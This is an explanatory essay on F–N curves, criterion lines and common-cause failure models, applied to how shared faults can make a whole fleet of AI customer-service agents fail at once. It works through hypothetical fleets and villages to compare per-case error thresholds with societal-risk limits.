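# F–N curves and large correlated failures in fleets of AI agents

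## Error rates for single cases and risk to many people at once

An F–N curve shows how often a hazard is likely to harm N or more people in a single accident. Safety engineers use it because average risk doesn't show how many people one accident could harm. A chemical plant can pose very little risk to each of its neighbours and still be capable of killing hundreds of them in one afternoon. AI agents raise a similar problem. A company's agent can get very few cases wrong, yet a single defect could make it fail every customer on the same day. Engineers developed their methods for explosions and gas clouds, and it is unclear how much of that work applies to faulty software.

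### Agents and fleets

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human checking of each step. Given an instruction in ordinary language, it works out a series of steps and then, for example, changes an account or issues a refund, whereas a plain chatbot produces text for somebody to read. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers could cover such systems, defines agents in much the same way and lists placing orders, moving funds and modifying software as typical actions.

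An agent's behavior depends largely on its model, prompt, tools and configuration. The model is the trained neural network that reads the case and chooses the next action. The prompt is a standing set of written instructions that the model receives with every case. The tools are software functions the model may call, such as a search of the order database. The configuration is the set of other settings, such as which actions need a person's approval. To handle ten thousand cases at once, a company runs ten thousand copies of the agent with these same four parts, so the copies have more in common than ten thousand human clerks would.

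A fleet, then, is all the running copies of an agent that share a model, prompt, tools or configuration, whichever customers they serve.

Fin, a customer service agent from the company formerly called Intercom, is a current example. Salesforce (2026), which agreed in June to buy the company for about $3.6 billion, says that Fin resolves customer queries from start to finish over chat, email, WhatsApp, text message, phone and Slack. ITPro's *Salesforce buys Fin for $3.6bn* reports that the vendor claims more than 12,000 customers for Fin on its website. The vendor also says that Fin can update accounts and process refunds, and that it resolves over two million conversations a week.

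The models are most of what those 12,000 businesses have in common. Fin runs on nine, including separate models that detect the customer's language, retrieve relevant documents, write the answer and decide when to hand the conversation to a human. The answering model applies each business's own help articles and policies, so Fin will correctly give different answers to the same question about returns at two businesses, but the same model writes both. A defect in one firm's help articles affects only that firm, while a defect in the answering model or the model that decides on handovers could affect all of them.

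One model change can affect many customers at once. In March 2026, Intercom replaced its answering model with an in-house one, Apex. Until then it had used models from outside laboratories, most recently Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) reports that Apex was handling about 100% of English-language chat and email conversations as of the week before the announcement. The company says the change was an improvement, and that one large gaming customer's share of resolved issues rose from 68% to 75% overnight. There is no reason to doubt that it helped, but a worse model, or a good one with an undetected flaw, would have reached the same customers in the same way.

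Agents that share any one part form a fleet, so fleets also overlap. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that in fourteen of its twenty case studies, agents in real use ran on off-the-shelf models with no further training. Trout and colleagues estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold about 80% of the market for the underlying models. Agents from two competing vendors may therefore belong to one fleet because they share a model, even though their different prompts and tools also place them in separate fleets.

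### How companies decide on release

Before a company releases an agent or a new version of one, it usually runs the agent on sample cases with known right outcomes, marks each case as a pass or a failure, and calculates the share that failed. It releases the agent if that share does not exceed a set limit, called a per-case error threshold. A threshold of 0.1% would allow one failure in a thousand cases.

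Microsoft's guidance for teams that build agents suggests minimum pass rates on test cases. For a medium-risk, customer-facing support agent, a pass rate below 95% on safety and personal data, 85% on correct use of tools, or 80% on factual accuracy "blocks shipping". For agents that give health, legal or financial advice with limited human oversight, the suggested pass rate on safety rises to 99% or more. Microsoft offers these figures as starting points for each team to adjust according to how bad a failure would be, how often users will trigger the behaviour, whether a human can step in, and who the users are.

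These four considerations are sensible, and the one about frequency takes some account of scale, since heavier use calls for a higher pass rate. But none of the four covers whether failures would happen separately or all at once. Microsoft does tell teams to look for patterns among failed test cases, which can expose a common cause, but this is a way to decide what to repair. The pass rate is the same whether the failures would be spread over a year or all happen on one day.

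Anthropic teaches a smaller version of the same gate in a course for teams that use its coding agent. An engineer turns 20 to 50 real tasks from recent work into tests, and all the tests run again on a schedule and whenever someone changes the agent's instructions. If a change lowers the pass rate, somebody must review it before it takes effect. Every failure in live use becomes a new test.

Test sets of that size are good at catching obvious breakage, which is what Anthropic recommends them for, but they cannot establish a very low error rate. If an agent passes 50 independent tests out of 50, its true error rate could still be nearly 6% (at the usual 95% confidence). To support a claim of 0.1%, a company would need about 3,000 cases without a failure. The 0.1% threshold used here is a round number that assumes much stricter testing than in the published examples.

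Of the twenty teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025, fifteen had no fixed set of test cases and relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions to different users and compares the results. An A/B test also compares averages over cases, so it doesn't show whether many cases could fail at once. In the study's survey, however, 74% of respondents said that people check the agent's outputs, and 68% of the agents ran for no more than ten steps before a human intervened. A specialist who reads every result before anyone acts on it may well notice that all of the day's results are wrong in the same way. Large failures are therefore most worrying for agents like Fin, which deal with the public directly.

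### Individual risk and societal risk

A per-case error rate is the chance that a single customer's case goes wrong. Safety engineers use a closely related measure called individual risk, which is the chance that a hazard harms a given person, usually over a year. They also measure societal risk, which is based on how often a hazard harms many people at once.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets separate limits for individual and societal risk. For members of the public who bear a risk for the wider good, HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) treats a chance of death above 1 in 10,000 per year as unacceptable and a chance of 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. Between the two figures, HSE expects operators to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For societal risk, HSE regards the risk of a single event killing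 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years.

The first limit already protects everyone, so the second needs its own justification. In a hypothetical village of 1,000 people, each resident lives alone with a gas heater that occasionally leaks, and has a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of dying from a leak. The village can expect 0.05 deaths a year, or one every twenty years on average, and each leak kills at most one person.

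A second village of 1,000 people has perfect heaters but a tank of poisonous gas in the middle. The tank bursts on average once in 4,000 years. When it does, the wind carries the gas over one of five districts, each equally likely, and the gas kills all 200 people who live there. A resident's chance of dying in a given year is 1 in 4,000 times 1 in 5, again 1 in 20,000. The expected number of deaths is 200 divided by 4,000, again 0.05 a year.

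Individual risk is the same in both villages and comfortably inside HSE's limit, so a resident who cared only about her own survival would have no reason to prefer either. But the tank can kill 200 people at once and is expected to do so more often than once in 5,000 years, which is intolerable under HSE's second limit. The heaters never come near that limit. Over eighty years, the heaters would kill about four people, while the tank would have a 98% chance of killing nobody, so anyone who went by the record would call the village with the tank safer.

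The difference also arises at real sites. O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment*, defines societal risk as the relationship between the frequency of harmful events and the number of people who suffer a specified level of harm. He reports that when a council asked about a new development near a hazardous site, HSE at the time based its advice on individual risk at that spot and on the size and type of the development, without counting the people who already lived nearby. Each new housing estate could therefore pass the check while the number of people a single accident could harm kept growing. When HSE did estimate societal risk around some 1,400 sites, about 50 exceeded the limit of 50 people in 5,000 years.

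A vendor that signs up customers for an agent is in much the same position as that council. Each new customer leaves the per-case error rate unchanged but adds one to the number of customers a single failure could affect.

HSE set its figures for deaths, and warns that its criterion for large accidents applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not hold for very different risks, such as a burst dam. A wrongly refused refund is very different from both. The distinction between the two kinds of risk may still apply to AI agents, but the numbers would have to be worked out again.

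### Fleet A and Fleet B

Two hypothetical fleets show how the distinction applies to agents. Each serves ten thousand customers and handles one case a day for each customer. Fin claims about as many customers but handles far more cases for each. Its two million conversations a week across 12,000 businesses come to roughly two dozen a day per business.

In Fleet A, one case in a thousand goes wrong, and the errors are independent, so a failure in one customer's case doesn't make a failure in another's more likely. Each error comes from something peculiar to the case, such as an oddly worded request or an order with an unusual history. Customers make a few complaints every day, and the vendor's staff can deal with them as they arrive.

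Fleet B makes these scattered errors half as often, in one case in two thousand. Unlike Fleet A, though, it has a one in two thousand chance each day that a shared fault, such as a bad edit to the prompt or a broken tool, makes the agent fail in all ten thousand cases. Most years pass without such a day. On an ordinary day Fleet B makes fewer errors than Fleet A, so a vendor who tested both then would choose it. But over the long run, the two fleets get almost exactly the same share of cases wrong.

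Fleet A resembles the village with the heaters, and Fleet B roughly resembles the village with the tank. Does even a carefully measured per-case error rate fail to reflect the difference between the fleets? If so, should the difference matter, given that each customer has about the same chance of a wrong result in either fleet? And if it should, what rule for releasing agents would take it into account?

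## How F–N curves and criterion lines work

A rule that distinguishes between the two villages, or the two fleets, must account for both the size and the frequency of each possible event. An F–N curve shows both on one plot, and a regulator can then draw a limit across it.

### Building a curve

An analyst starts with a list of possible accidents, each with a death toll and a yearly frequency. *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an engineering textbook from the Dutch university TU Delft, gives an example with two accidents. One kills 10 people and has a probability of 0.01 per year. The other kills 100 people and has a probability of 0.001 per year.

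F(n) is the total frequency of accidents that kill n or more people. Both accidents kill at least ten, so F(n) is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011 for every n from 1 to 10. Only the larger accident kills eleven or more, so F(n) is 0.001 from n = 11 to n = 100, and zero after that. The curve looks like a staircase going down to the right, with a step just after each accident's death toll.

| n | Accidents that count | F(n) per year | Sum of F(n) over the range |
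|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | both | 0.011 | 10 × 0.011 = 0.11 |
| 11 to 100 | the larger one | 0.001 | 90 × 0.001 = 0.09 |
| over 100 | none | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.2. The expected number of deaths per year is 0.01 × 10 plus 0.001 × 100, which is also 0.2. The two figures always agree. An accident that kills N people with frequency f adds f to F(1), to F(2) and so on up to F(N). It therefore adds f exactly N times, and f times N is what it contributes to expected deaths. Over all the accidents on the list,

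F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + … = expected deaths per year.

The area under the staircase is therefore the expected harm, which is 0.05 for both villages. The village with the heaters has one tall, narrow step, because F(1) = 0.05 and F(n) = 0 for every larger n. The village with the tank has a long, low step, because F(n) = 0.00025 for every n from 1 to 200.

The two areas would look very different on a typical F–N plot because both axes are usually logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios. Engineers need this scale because the frequencies on one plot may run from once in ten years to once in a hundred million years. But it gives the range from 1 to 10 deaths the same width as the range from 100 to 1,000, which covers a hundred times as many deaths. A reader can take sizes and frequencies from such a plot but can't judge expected harm by eye.

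TU Delft's example uses probabilities, while most F–N curves use frequencies. The two are nearly equal for rare accidents but differ for common ones, because a frequency can exceed one per year and a probability can't exceed one. The values for rare accidents come mostly from models of what could go wrong, because few sites have any record of such accidents. Analysts can also only include a limited set of scenarios. If they leave out a serious one, the curve is too low, and readers can't tell this from the plot.

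According to TU Delft, the horizontal axis can show any measurable quantity, not just deaths, and engineers call a curve that plots financial damage an FD curve. A curve for AI agents could count customers who received a wrong result.

### Where the limits came from

The early work was on nuclear reactors. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, plotted the probability of a reactor accident against the amount of radioactive iodine it would release, and drew a limit line. WASH-1400, the US reactor safety study of 1975, put deaths on the horizontal axis and compared the curve for a hundred nuclear plants with curves for air crashes, fires, dam failures and natural disasters.

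Engineers in other fields then used such comparisons to argue that a project was safe enough. TU Delft describes a petrochemical storage site in Tokyo Bay whose tanks stood on soft, artificially filled ground, where an earthquake could damage them. The client had to convince the regulator that a spill into the bay was unlikely enough, so the project team plotted the site's risk beside the risks of existing engineering works around the world. The argument holds only if society has accepted the risk of whatever it has already built, which is not obviously true.

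HSE reached its own limit in a similar way, from a study of Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where people lived close to major industrial installations. Parliament discussed the reports on how a major accident could affect them, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE based its limit on that level of risk, and an advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous substances. The figure of 50 deaths in 5,000 years thus comes from a political judgement about one place, not from the value of a life or a theory of why large accidents are worse.

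### The criterion line

A criterion line extends a limit to events of every size. The usual form is

C(n) = L/n^α,

where C(n) is the highest frequency the regulator allows for events that kill n people or more. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log C(n) = log L − α log n, so the limit is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with slope −α. L is the line's base point, the limit at n = 1. A larger L raises the whole line, and a larger α makes it fall faster.

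A regulator may also add cut-offs. TU Delft's teaching chapter *Safety Standards* lists these alongside the base point and the slope. A vertical cut-off at, say, 1,000 deaths rules out any larger event, however rare. A horizontal cut-off sets a frequency below which the regulator disregards events.

Some cut-offs on published diagrams are accidental. According to notes of a meeting between HSE and UKOPA (2007), the association of British pipeline operators, HSE said the vertical drops at 100 and 1,000 deaths on its own lines were by-products of how it calculated total risk.

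A system passes if its curve never rises above the line. To score how far it passes or fails, an analyst divides F(n) by C(n) at every n and takes the largest ratio. A score of 1 means the curve just touches the line, and a score of 5 means the frequency is five times the limit at the worst n.

### The British and Dutch limits

HSE's published criterion is a single point, C(50) = 1/5,000. Its 2001 document gives no slope, so anyone who wants a limit for 500 deaths has to choose one. For other death tolls, HSE refers the reader to another publication, but the reference number leads to government guidelines on scientific advice, apparently by mistake.

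With a slope of −1, the base point is L = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, so the line is C(n) = 0.01/n and the limit for 500 deaths is 1 in 50,000 per year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites, assumes a slope of −1. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", and COMAH for the regulations on major accident hazards. With a slope of −2, the base point is L = 50² × 1/5,000 = 0.5, so the line is C(n) = 0.5/n² and the limit for 500 deaths drops to 1 in 500,000 per year.

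The Dutch line for hazardous industrial sites also has a slope of −2 but starts from a much lower base point. According to TU Delft, it is C(n) = 0.001/n².

| Deaths in one event | HSE's point, slope −1 | HSE's point, slope −2 | Dutch line, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
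| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 250 million |

A steeper line through HSE's point is stricter above 50 deaths and more lenient below. With a slope of −2, the limit for accidents that kill 10 or more people would be 1 in 200 per year, five times as frequent as with a slope of −1. A regulator who wants to be stricter about catastrophes without relaxing the rules for small accidents therefore has to lower the point as well as steepen the line.

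At 50 deaths, the Dutch line is 500 times as strict as HSE's criterion, but the two have different purposes. HSE's criterion marks the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. A Dutch authority may approve a site above the Dutch line if it gives its reasons.

The Dutch slope has a possible derivation, which TU Delft sets out. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed a national limit on the average number of deaths per year plus three times the standard deviation, a measure of how far a year's deaths typically stray from the average. The sum may not exceed 100β, where β is a policy factor that is smaller when people have not chosen the risk. Suppose that there are 1,000 independent sites, and that each has one possible accident, which kills n people with probability p per year. For rare accidents, the standard deviation of the national total is about n√(1,000p). The average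 is small by comparison if n is ten or more, so the limit is roughly

3n√(1,000p) ≤ 100β.

With β = 0.03, the right-hand side is 3. Dividing by 3 and squaring gives 1,000pn² ≤ 1, or p ≤ 0.001/n², which is the Dutch line. The exponent is 2 because the rule limits a standard deviation, which grows with the size of an accident but only with the square root of its probability.

The base point is less secure because the match depends on which β one chooses. TU Delft's table gives β as 0.01 for a factory that brings its neighbours no benefit, which would make the line nine times as strict.

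### Why engineers call a slope of −1 neutral

On a line with slope −1, frequency times deaths is the same everywhere. At HSE's limit, a possible accident with 50 deaths contributes 50/5,000 = 0.01 expected deaths per year, and one with 500 deaths contributes 500/50,000, which is also 0.01. Larger accidents must be rarer, but only in proportion to their size. Engineers call such a line risk neutral.

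With a slope of −2, an event with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer. The accident with 500 deaths may then contribute only 500/500,000 = 0.001 expected deaths per year. Engineers call this line risk averse because it allows less expected harm from large events than from small ones. TU Delft says the motive is public aversion to accidents with many victims, though whether that aversion justifies a stricter limit is a separate question.

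How the two villages compare depends on the slope of the line. HSE's single point separates them, but extending it to a line with slope −1 removes the difference. The heaters have F(1) = 0.05 against a limit of 0.01, a score of 5. The tank has F(200) = 1/4,000 against a limit of 1/20,000, also a score of 5. With a slope of −2, the heaters score 0.1 and pass, while the tank scores 20 and fails. HSE's criterion was never meant to judge household heaters, so this exercise stretches it well beyond its purpose. But it shows that a line must be steeper than the neutral slope of −1 to give a reason to prefer the heaters to the tank.

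Even the word "neutral" needs care. Niels Peter Høj, an engineering consultant, points out in the slides *F-N Criterion lines* that the label fits hazards with only one size of accident. Any such hazard that just touches the line C(n) = 0.01/n has 0.01 expected deaths per year. A hazard with accidents of many sizes can have a curve that follows the line all the way from 1 to 1,000 deaths. Its expected deaths are the sum of F(n), which is

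0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075.

Both hazards score exactly 1, but one has 7.5 times as many expected deaths as the other. Without a cut-off the gap could be larger, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A line with slope −1 therefore limits expected deaths only if something else limits the size of an accident.

HSE seems to have used the same calculation in its guidance for inspectors, where it converted its extended criterion into a limit of 75,000 on expected deaths. The guidance gives no unit, but if the unit is deaths per million years, the limit is 0.075 deaths per year, which equals the area under HSE's line up to 1,000 deaths.

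### What HSE's criterion covers, and its status today

HSE warned that its criterion might not be valid for some risks, including burst dams and crushing in a sports stadium. It described its limits for deaths as "merely guidelines" to be used with common sense, and said some were already under review. It intended the 50-death figure particularly for cases where there is some choice about accepting the hazard, such as a chemical site that wants to go on operating next to a housing estate. HSE defended F–N curves only as a helpful tool in the absence of much else.

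The criterion also applies to a "single major industrial activity". HSE's definition counts all the chemical plants and stores that one company controls at one location as one activity. A cross-country pipeline also counts as one activity, as does a railway line that carries dangerous goods. Without this definition, a company could divide a site on paper and claim the full limit for each part.

In practice the limit was weaker than the word "intolerable" suggests. In guidance for inspectors that it has since withdrawn, HSE called the top region for societal risk "uncomfortably high" and said its policy at the time was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. Operators were to make cheap improvements voluntarily, and larger ones could wait until old plant reached the end of its life. The guidance confirmed that the only criterion for societal risk Britain had adopted was the one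 in the 2001 document.

HSE has moved the 2001 document to the National Archive. On a web page for its inspectors, last updated in June 2025, HSE says it is republishing the framework online with "no intent to change the principles".

The UK may come to treat nuclear risk differently. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. In its March 2026 response to the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), the UK Government promised an independent panel to examine how regulators and industry interpret the framework. The promise covers only nuclear regulation, not the criterion for chemical sites.

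### Evans and Verlander's objection

The best-known criticism of criterion lines concerns their logic and would apply at any slope. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argued that such lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. One can reject the line as a rule for judging the curve and still accept the curve itself, which only presents an analyst's estimates.

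The charge of unreasonableness arises because the score depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line, or rises furthest above it. Suppose a company compares two designs for a plant under HSE's line with slope −1. The first has Høj's curve, which follows the line up to 1,000 deaths, and it scores 1. The second has one possible accident, which kills 50 people once in 4,500 years on average. It scores 1.11 and fails. Yet the first design is expected to kill nearly seven times as many people, 0.075 a year against 0.011.

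The charge of inconsistency is more serious. Evans and Høj (2023) set out the proof in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*. If two systems are each just tolerable, the two together should also be just tolerable, provided the limit for the pair is the sum of the separate limits. Neither system has changed, and the regulator has only chosen to consider them together.

Their example uses the line C(n) = 1/n. System 1 has an accident with 10 deaths at a frequency of 0.1 per year, so its score is 0.1 × 10 = 1. System 2 has an accident with 100 deaths at 0.01 per year, so its score is also 0.01 × 100 = 1, and both systems just touch the line.

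The limit for the pair is 1/n + 1/n = 2/n. The combined curve is 0.11 for every n up to 10, and 0.01 from there to 100. The ratio of the curve to the limit is 0.11 × 10/2 = 0.55 at n = 10 and 0.01 × 100/2 = 0.5 at n = 100. The score is the larger of the two, 0.55. Each system alone is right at its limit, but the pair assessed as one system is at least 45% below the combined limit.

This happens because the systems reach their limits at different accident sizes. At n = 100, System 1 adds nothing to the combined curve, but its full allowance is still included in the combined limit. At n = 10, System 2 adds 0.1 to the combined limit but only 0.01 to the combined curve. A score based on one point of the curve doesn't show that each system has used its whole allowance somewhere else.

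If a regulator holds the pair to the original line of 1/n instead of adding the limits, the score at n = 10 is 0.11 × 10 = 1.1, and the pair fails although each half passes. To give the pair a score of exactly 1, the regulator would have to set the limit at 1.1/n, a figure that comes from these two curves and would be wrong for most others. HSE's definition of a single activity settles which plants to count together, which prevents the most obvious abuse, but it doesn't explain why the same tanks should become more or less tolerable when a company sells half its site.

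### Expected disutility

Evans and Verlander would replace the criterion line with a limit on total disutility. A regulator first chooses a number u(n), the disutility, to represent how bad an accident with n deaths is. The analyst then multiplies the disutility of each possible accident by its frequency and adds up the results. The best system is the one with the smallest total, and a system is tolerable if its total does not exceed the limit.

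If u(n) = n, the total is the expected number of deaths. Each system in the example then has a total of 1 and a limit of 1, and the pair has a total of 2 and a limit of 2. For any choice of u, both the totals and the limits add when systems are combined, so a system can't improve its standing by merging with another.

The rule can also allow for catastrophe aversion. Høj shows that a slope of −α corresponds to a disutility of n^α, so a slope of −2 amounts to squaring the death toll. The village with the heaters then has a total of 0.05 × 1² = 0.05, and the village with the tank has 0.00025 × 200² = 10, 200 times as much. The steeper criterion line gave the same ratio between their scores, 20 to 0.1.

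A slope of −2 looks more drastic in this form than on a plot. Høj starts from a value of 7 million Swiss francs for preventing one death. With a slope of −2, each death in an accident that kills 100 people counts for 700 million francs, and the whole accident for 70 billion. An accident that kills 1,000 people counts for 7 trillion. With a slope of −3, that last figure becomes 7,000 trillion. Høj puts the yearly output of the world economy at less than 100 trillion. He recommends that analysts estimate the indirect consequences of large accidents directly instead of using an exponent to represent them.

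Expected disutility is hard to use in practice because somebody has to decide on u for every size of accident, and people disagree about much simpler comparisons. HSE observed in 2001 that there were no generally agreed weights for the death of a child compared with that of an elderly person, or for a death from a dreaded cause such as cancer. Choosing the slope of a criterion line is a similar judgement, but a regulator can anchor the line to one case that the public has already argued over, as HSE did with Canvey Island.

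Defenders of criterion lines can also say that Evans and Verlander expect too much of them. A line may still be useful for identifying sites that need a closer look, with the decision left to a fuller assessment. Dutch practice, as TU Delft describes it, is close to this. Authorities use the line as a reference within a broader assessment, and they have to justify the risk whether or not a site exceeds the line.

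This is a fair defence of the Dutch practice. An inconsistency matters less if nobody treats the score as a verdict, and a plot can show a possible accident with 500 deaths that a single total would hide. It is a weaker defence of HSE's wording, because "intolerable" is a verdict. HSE's quick screening tools also worked with totals and used the line only to set the boundary, and HSE came to prefer expected deaths as the guide. An inspector can reasonably use a line to decide which site to visit first, but Evans and Verlander's objection still applies when choosing between two designs of the same plant.

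## How a shared fault passes a per-case error threshold

Fleet A and Fleet B both get about 0.1% of cases wrong in the long run, so they must both pass or both fail a per-case error threshold applied to their true rates. But a company rarely knows the true rates and has to estimate them from tests, and Fleet B will look better in those tests on almost any day.

### The daily count in each fleet

Fleet A handles N = 10,000 cases a day and gets each one wrong with probability p = 0.001, so it averages 10 errors a day, or 3,650 a year. Because the errors are independent, the daily number of errors follows a binomial distribution with variance Np(1−p) = 9.99 and a standard deviation of about 3.2.

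Fleet A makes between 4 and 16 errors on about 96% of days. A day with 30 or more errors should occur about once every 11,000 years. The probability that all 10,000 cases fail on the same day is 0.001 to the power of 10,000, which is a decimal point followed by 29,999 zeros and a 1.

Fleet B makes 5 errors on average on an ordinary day, and 10,000 on the one day in 2,000 when the shared fault occurs. The daily mean is

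0.9995 × 5 + 0.0005 × 10,000 = 4.9975 + 5 = 9.9975,

which is 3,649 wrong cases a year, one fewer than in Fleet A. Half of them are scattered errors, and the other half fall on days with a shared fault.

The two kinds of day differ by 9,995 errors, which contributes 0.0005 × 0.9995 × 9,995² ≈ 49,925 to the variance of the daily count. The scattered errors add only 5, so the standard deviation is √49,930 ≈ 223, about 70 times Fleet A's. No actual day differs from the mean by about this much, because Fleet B makes either very few errors in a day or 10,000.

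The difference persists over a whole year. Fleet A's yearly total has a standard deviation of about 60, so it nearly always lies between 3,500 and 3,800. Fleet B's total depends on how many shared faults occur.

| Shared faults in the year | Chance | Wrong cases, on average | Share of cases wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.3% | 1,825 | 0.05% |
| one | 15.2% | 11,820 | 0.32% |
| two or more | 1.5% | 21,815 or more | 0.60% or more |

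Fleet B has an error rate of 0.05% in about five years out of six, and at least three times the threshold in the others. Its long-run average is 0.1%, but no single year comes close to that. The chance of five years in a row without a shared fault is 40%, so a vendor could easily run Fleet B for that long and accurately report half the error rate of a competitor with Fleet A.

The fleets' F–N curves differ in the same way as those of the two villages. Each of Fleet A's errors has its own cause and counts as a separate event with one victim, so F(1) is 3,650 a year and F(n) is zero for every larger n. Fleet B has about 1,824 events a year with one victim. It also has events with 10,000 victims, which occur 0.0005 × 365 ≈ 0.18 times a year, or about once every five and a half years. Its curve drops from about 1,824 at n = 1 to 0.18 at n = 2 and stays there until n = 10,000. The area under this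 flat part is 0.1825 × 10,000 = 1,825 victims a year, about as many as all the single-victim events produce.

### Failure correlation

Failure correlation, ρ, measures how strongly failure in one case goes with failure in another. It is 0 if the cases fail independently, and 1 if either all of them fail or none does. The variance of a total is the sum of the variances of its parts plus a covariance for every ordered pair of parts. Each of the N cases has variance p(1−p), and each of the N(N−1) pairs has covariance ρp(1−p). For cases that all have the same error probability and the same correlation with one another, the variance of the daily count is therefore

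Np(1−p) [1 + (N−1)ρ].

When ρ = 0, this formula reduces to the binomial variance. When two of Fleet B's cases both fail, the shared fault is almost always the cause, so their covariance is about 0.0005. Dividing that by the variance of a single case, about 0.001, gives a ρ of about 0.5. The bracketed term is then about 5,000, and multiplying it by 10 gives the variance of roughly 50,000 found above.

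If one of Fleet A's customers gets a wrong result, the chance that another customer's case failed that day is still 0.1%. In Fleet B, where errors are correlated, the chance is about 50%.

A much weaker correlation would still matter in a fleet of this size, because the formula multiplies ρ by N−1. With ρ = 0.001, the variance would be 11 times the binomial value. Nobody would notice this correlation by comparing pairs of cases, since a failure in one case would raise another's chance of failure only from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

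### The beta factor

Reliability engineers faced the same problem with backup equipment. A plant may install a second pump in case the first breaks, but a flood can stop both. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, define a common-cause failure as a concurrent failure of two or more components resulting from a shared cause and a coupling mechanism. In Fleet B, the shared cause might be a bad edit to the prompt, and the coupling mechanism would be that every copy of the agent loads the same prompt.

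The beta-factor model is the simplest and most widely used way to include such failures in a calculation. It assumes that a share β of a component's failures come from common causes, which make every component in the group fail. The component's total failure rate λ is then the sum of an independent part, (1−β)λ, and a common-cause part, βλ. Fleet A has β = 0. In Fleet B, the shared fault accounts for 0.0005 of a total error rate of 0.001, so β is about one half.

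Fleet B's β of one half is high by the standards of engineered safety systems. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, provides a checklist about design and working practices for estimating β. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital control systems in nuclear plants, uses Humphreys' scoring method. An assessor grades eight features of the system from A to E, adds up the corresponding scores and divides by 51,000. The result ranges from 0.001, when every feature gets the best grade, to 0.3, when every feature gets the worst, so the method can't produce a value as high as Fleet B's.

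Fleet B may still be realistic, because a vendor gives every customer the same agent, whereas designers of safety systems deliberately separate their backup equipment. But its β is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Only evidence about how agents fail could show whether it is too high or too low.

β also doesn't determine how many customers a shared fault affects. Suppose that a fault hits a random tenth of Fleet B's customers, but ten times as often, on one day in 200. The average error rate is still about 0.1%, and β is still one half. Yet the largest event now has about 1,000 victims instead of 10,000, ρ falls to about 0.05, and the standard deviation of the daily count falls to about 70. Engineers call a shock that disables every component a lethal shock, and they have other models for shocks that disable only some. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and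 Mean Time-to-Failure*, calibrated 31 failure models to a common beta factor for pairs of components, although the models differ in how many components fail at once.

The alpha-factor model describes these sizes using α_j, which *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) defines as the fraction of failure events in which exactly j components fail. In Fleet B, α₁ is about 0.9999 and α₁₀,₀₀₀ is about 0.0001. The shared fault thus causes half of all wrong results but accounts for only about one in ten thousand entries in an incident log, so counting entries would greatly understate its importance.

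The same paper observes that engineers generally have a lot of information about a component's total failure rate and very little about common-cause failures. For Fleet B, an ordinary year yields about 1,825 scattered errors, enough to estimate their rate to within about 5%, but no observations of the shared fault.

### Why a larger fleet doesn't help

Insurers and lenders often rely on size to make losses predictable. A lender with thousands of small loans can forecast quite accurately what share will default, as long as the borrowers don't all get into trouble together. A vendor might hope that its fleet will likewise become more predictable as it gains customers.

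Expected shortfall is the average harm over the worst stated fraction of days or years. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026, Theorem 2.4) prove that expected shortfall per agent falls towards the mean as a fleet grows, unless the agents share a common shock, in which case it stays above the mean however large the fleet becomes.

In their model, each agent's harm has two parts. One is independent of everything else and has mean μ. The other comes from a shock that occurs with probability s and does each agent harm M on average. As the fleet grows, the independent parts average out to μ, and only two outcomes remain for the fleet's average harm: μ without the shock, and M + μ with it. If the worst fraction w of days is large enough to include every shock, then shocks make up s/w of those days. The expected shortfall per agent therefore approaches

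Ms/w + μ,

while the mean is Ms + μ. The shortfall is larger whenever w is less than 1 and the shock is possible at all.

For Fleet B, M is 1 wrong case per customer, and s and μ are both 0.0005. The formula gives 0.0005/0.05 + 0.0005 = 1.05% of cases wrong over the worst 5% of days, compared with a mean of 0.1%. The formula holds for very large fleets, and the figures for smaller fleets come from direct calculation.

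| Customers | Fleet A, worst 5% of days | Fleet B, worst 5% of days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.10% wrong | 2.00% wrong |
| 10,000 | 0.17% wrong | 1.10% wrong |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11% wrong | 1.05% wrong |
| no limit | 0.10% wrong | 1.05% wrong |

With 100 customers the two fleets are fairly similar, because even Fleet A may get one or two cases wrong on a bad day. As the number of customers grows, Fleet A's excess over the mean almost disappears. Fleet B's shortfall hardly changes after the first 10,000 customers, and each percentage point represents more people as the fleet grows.

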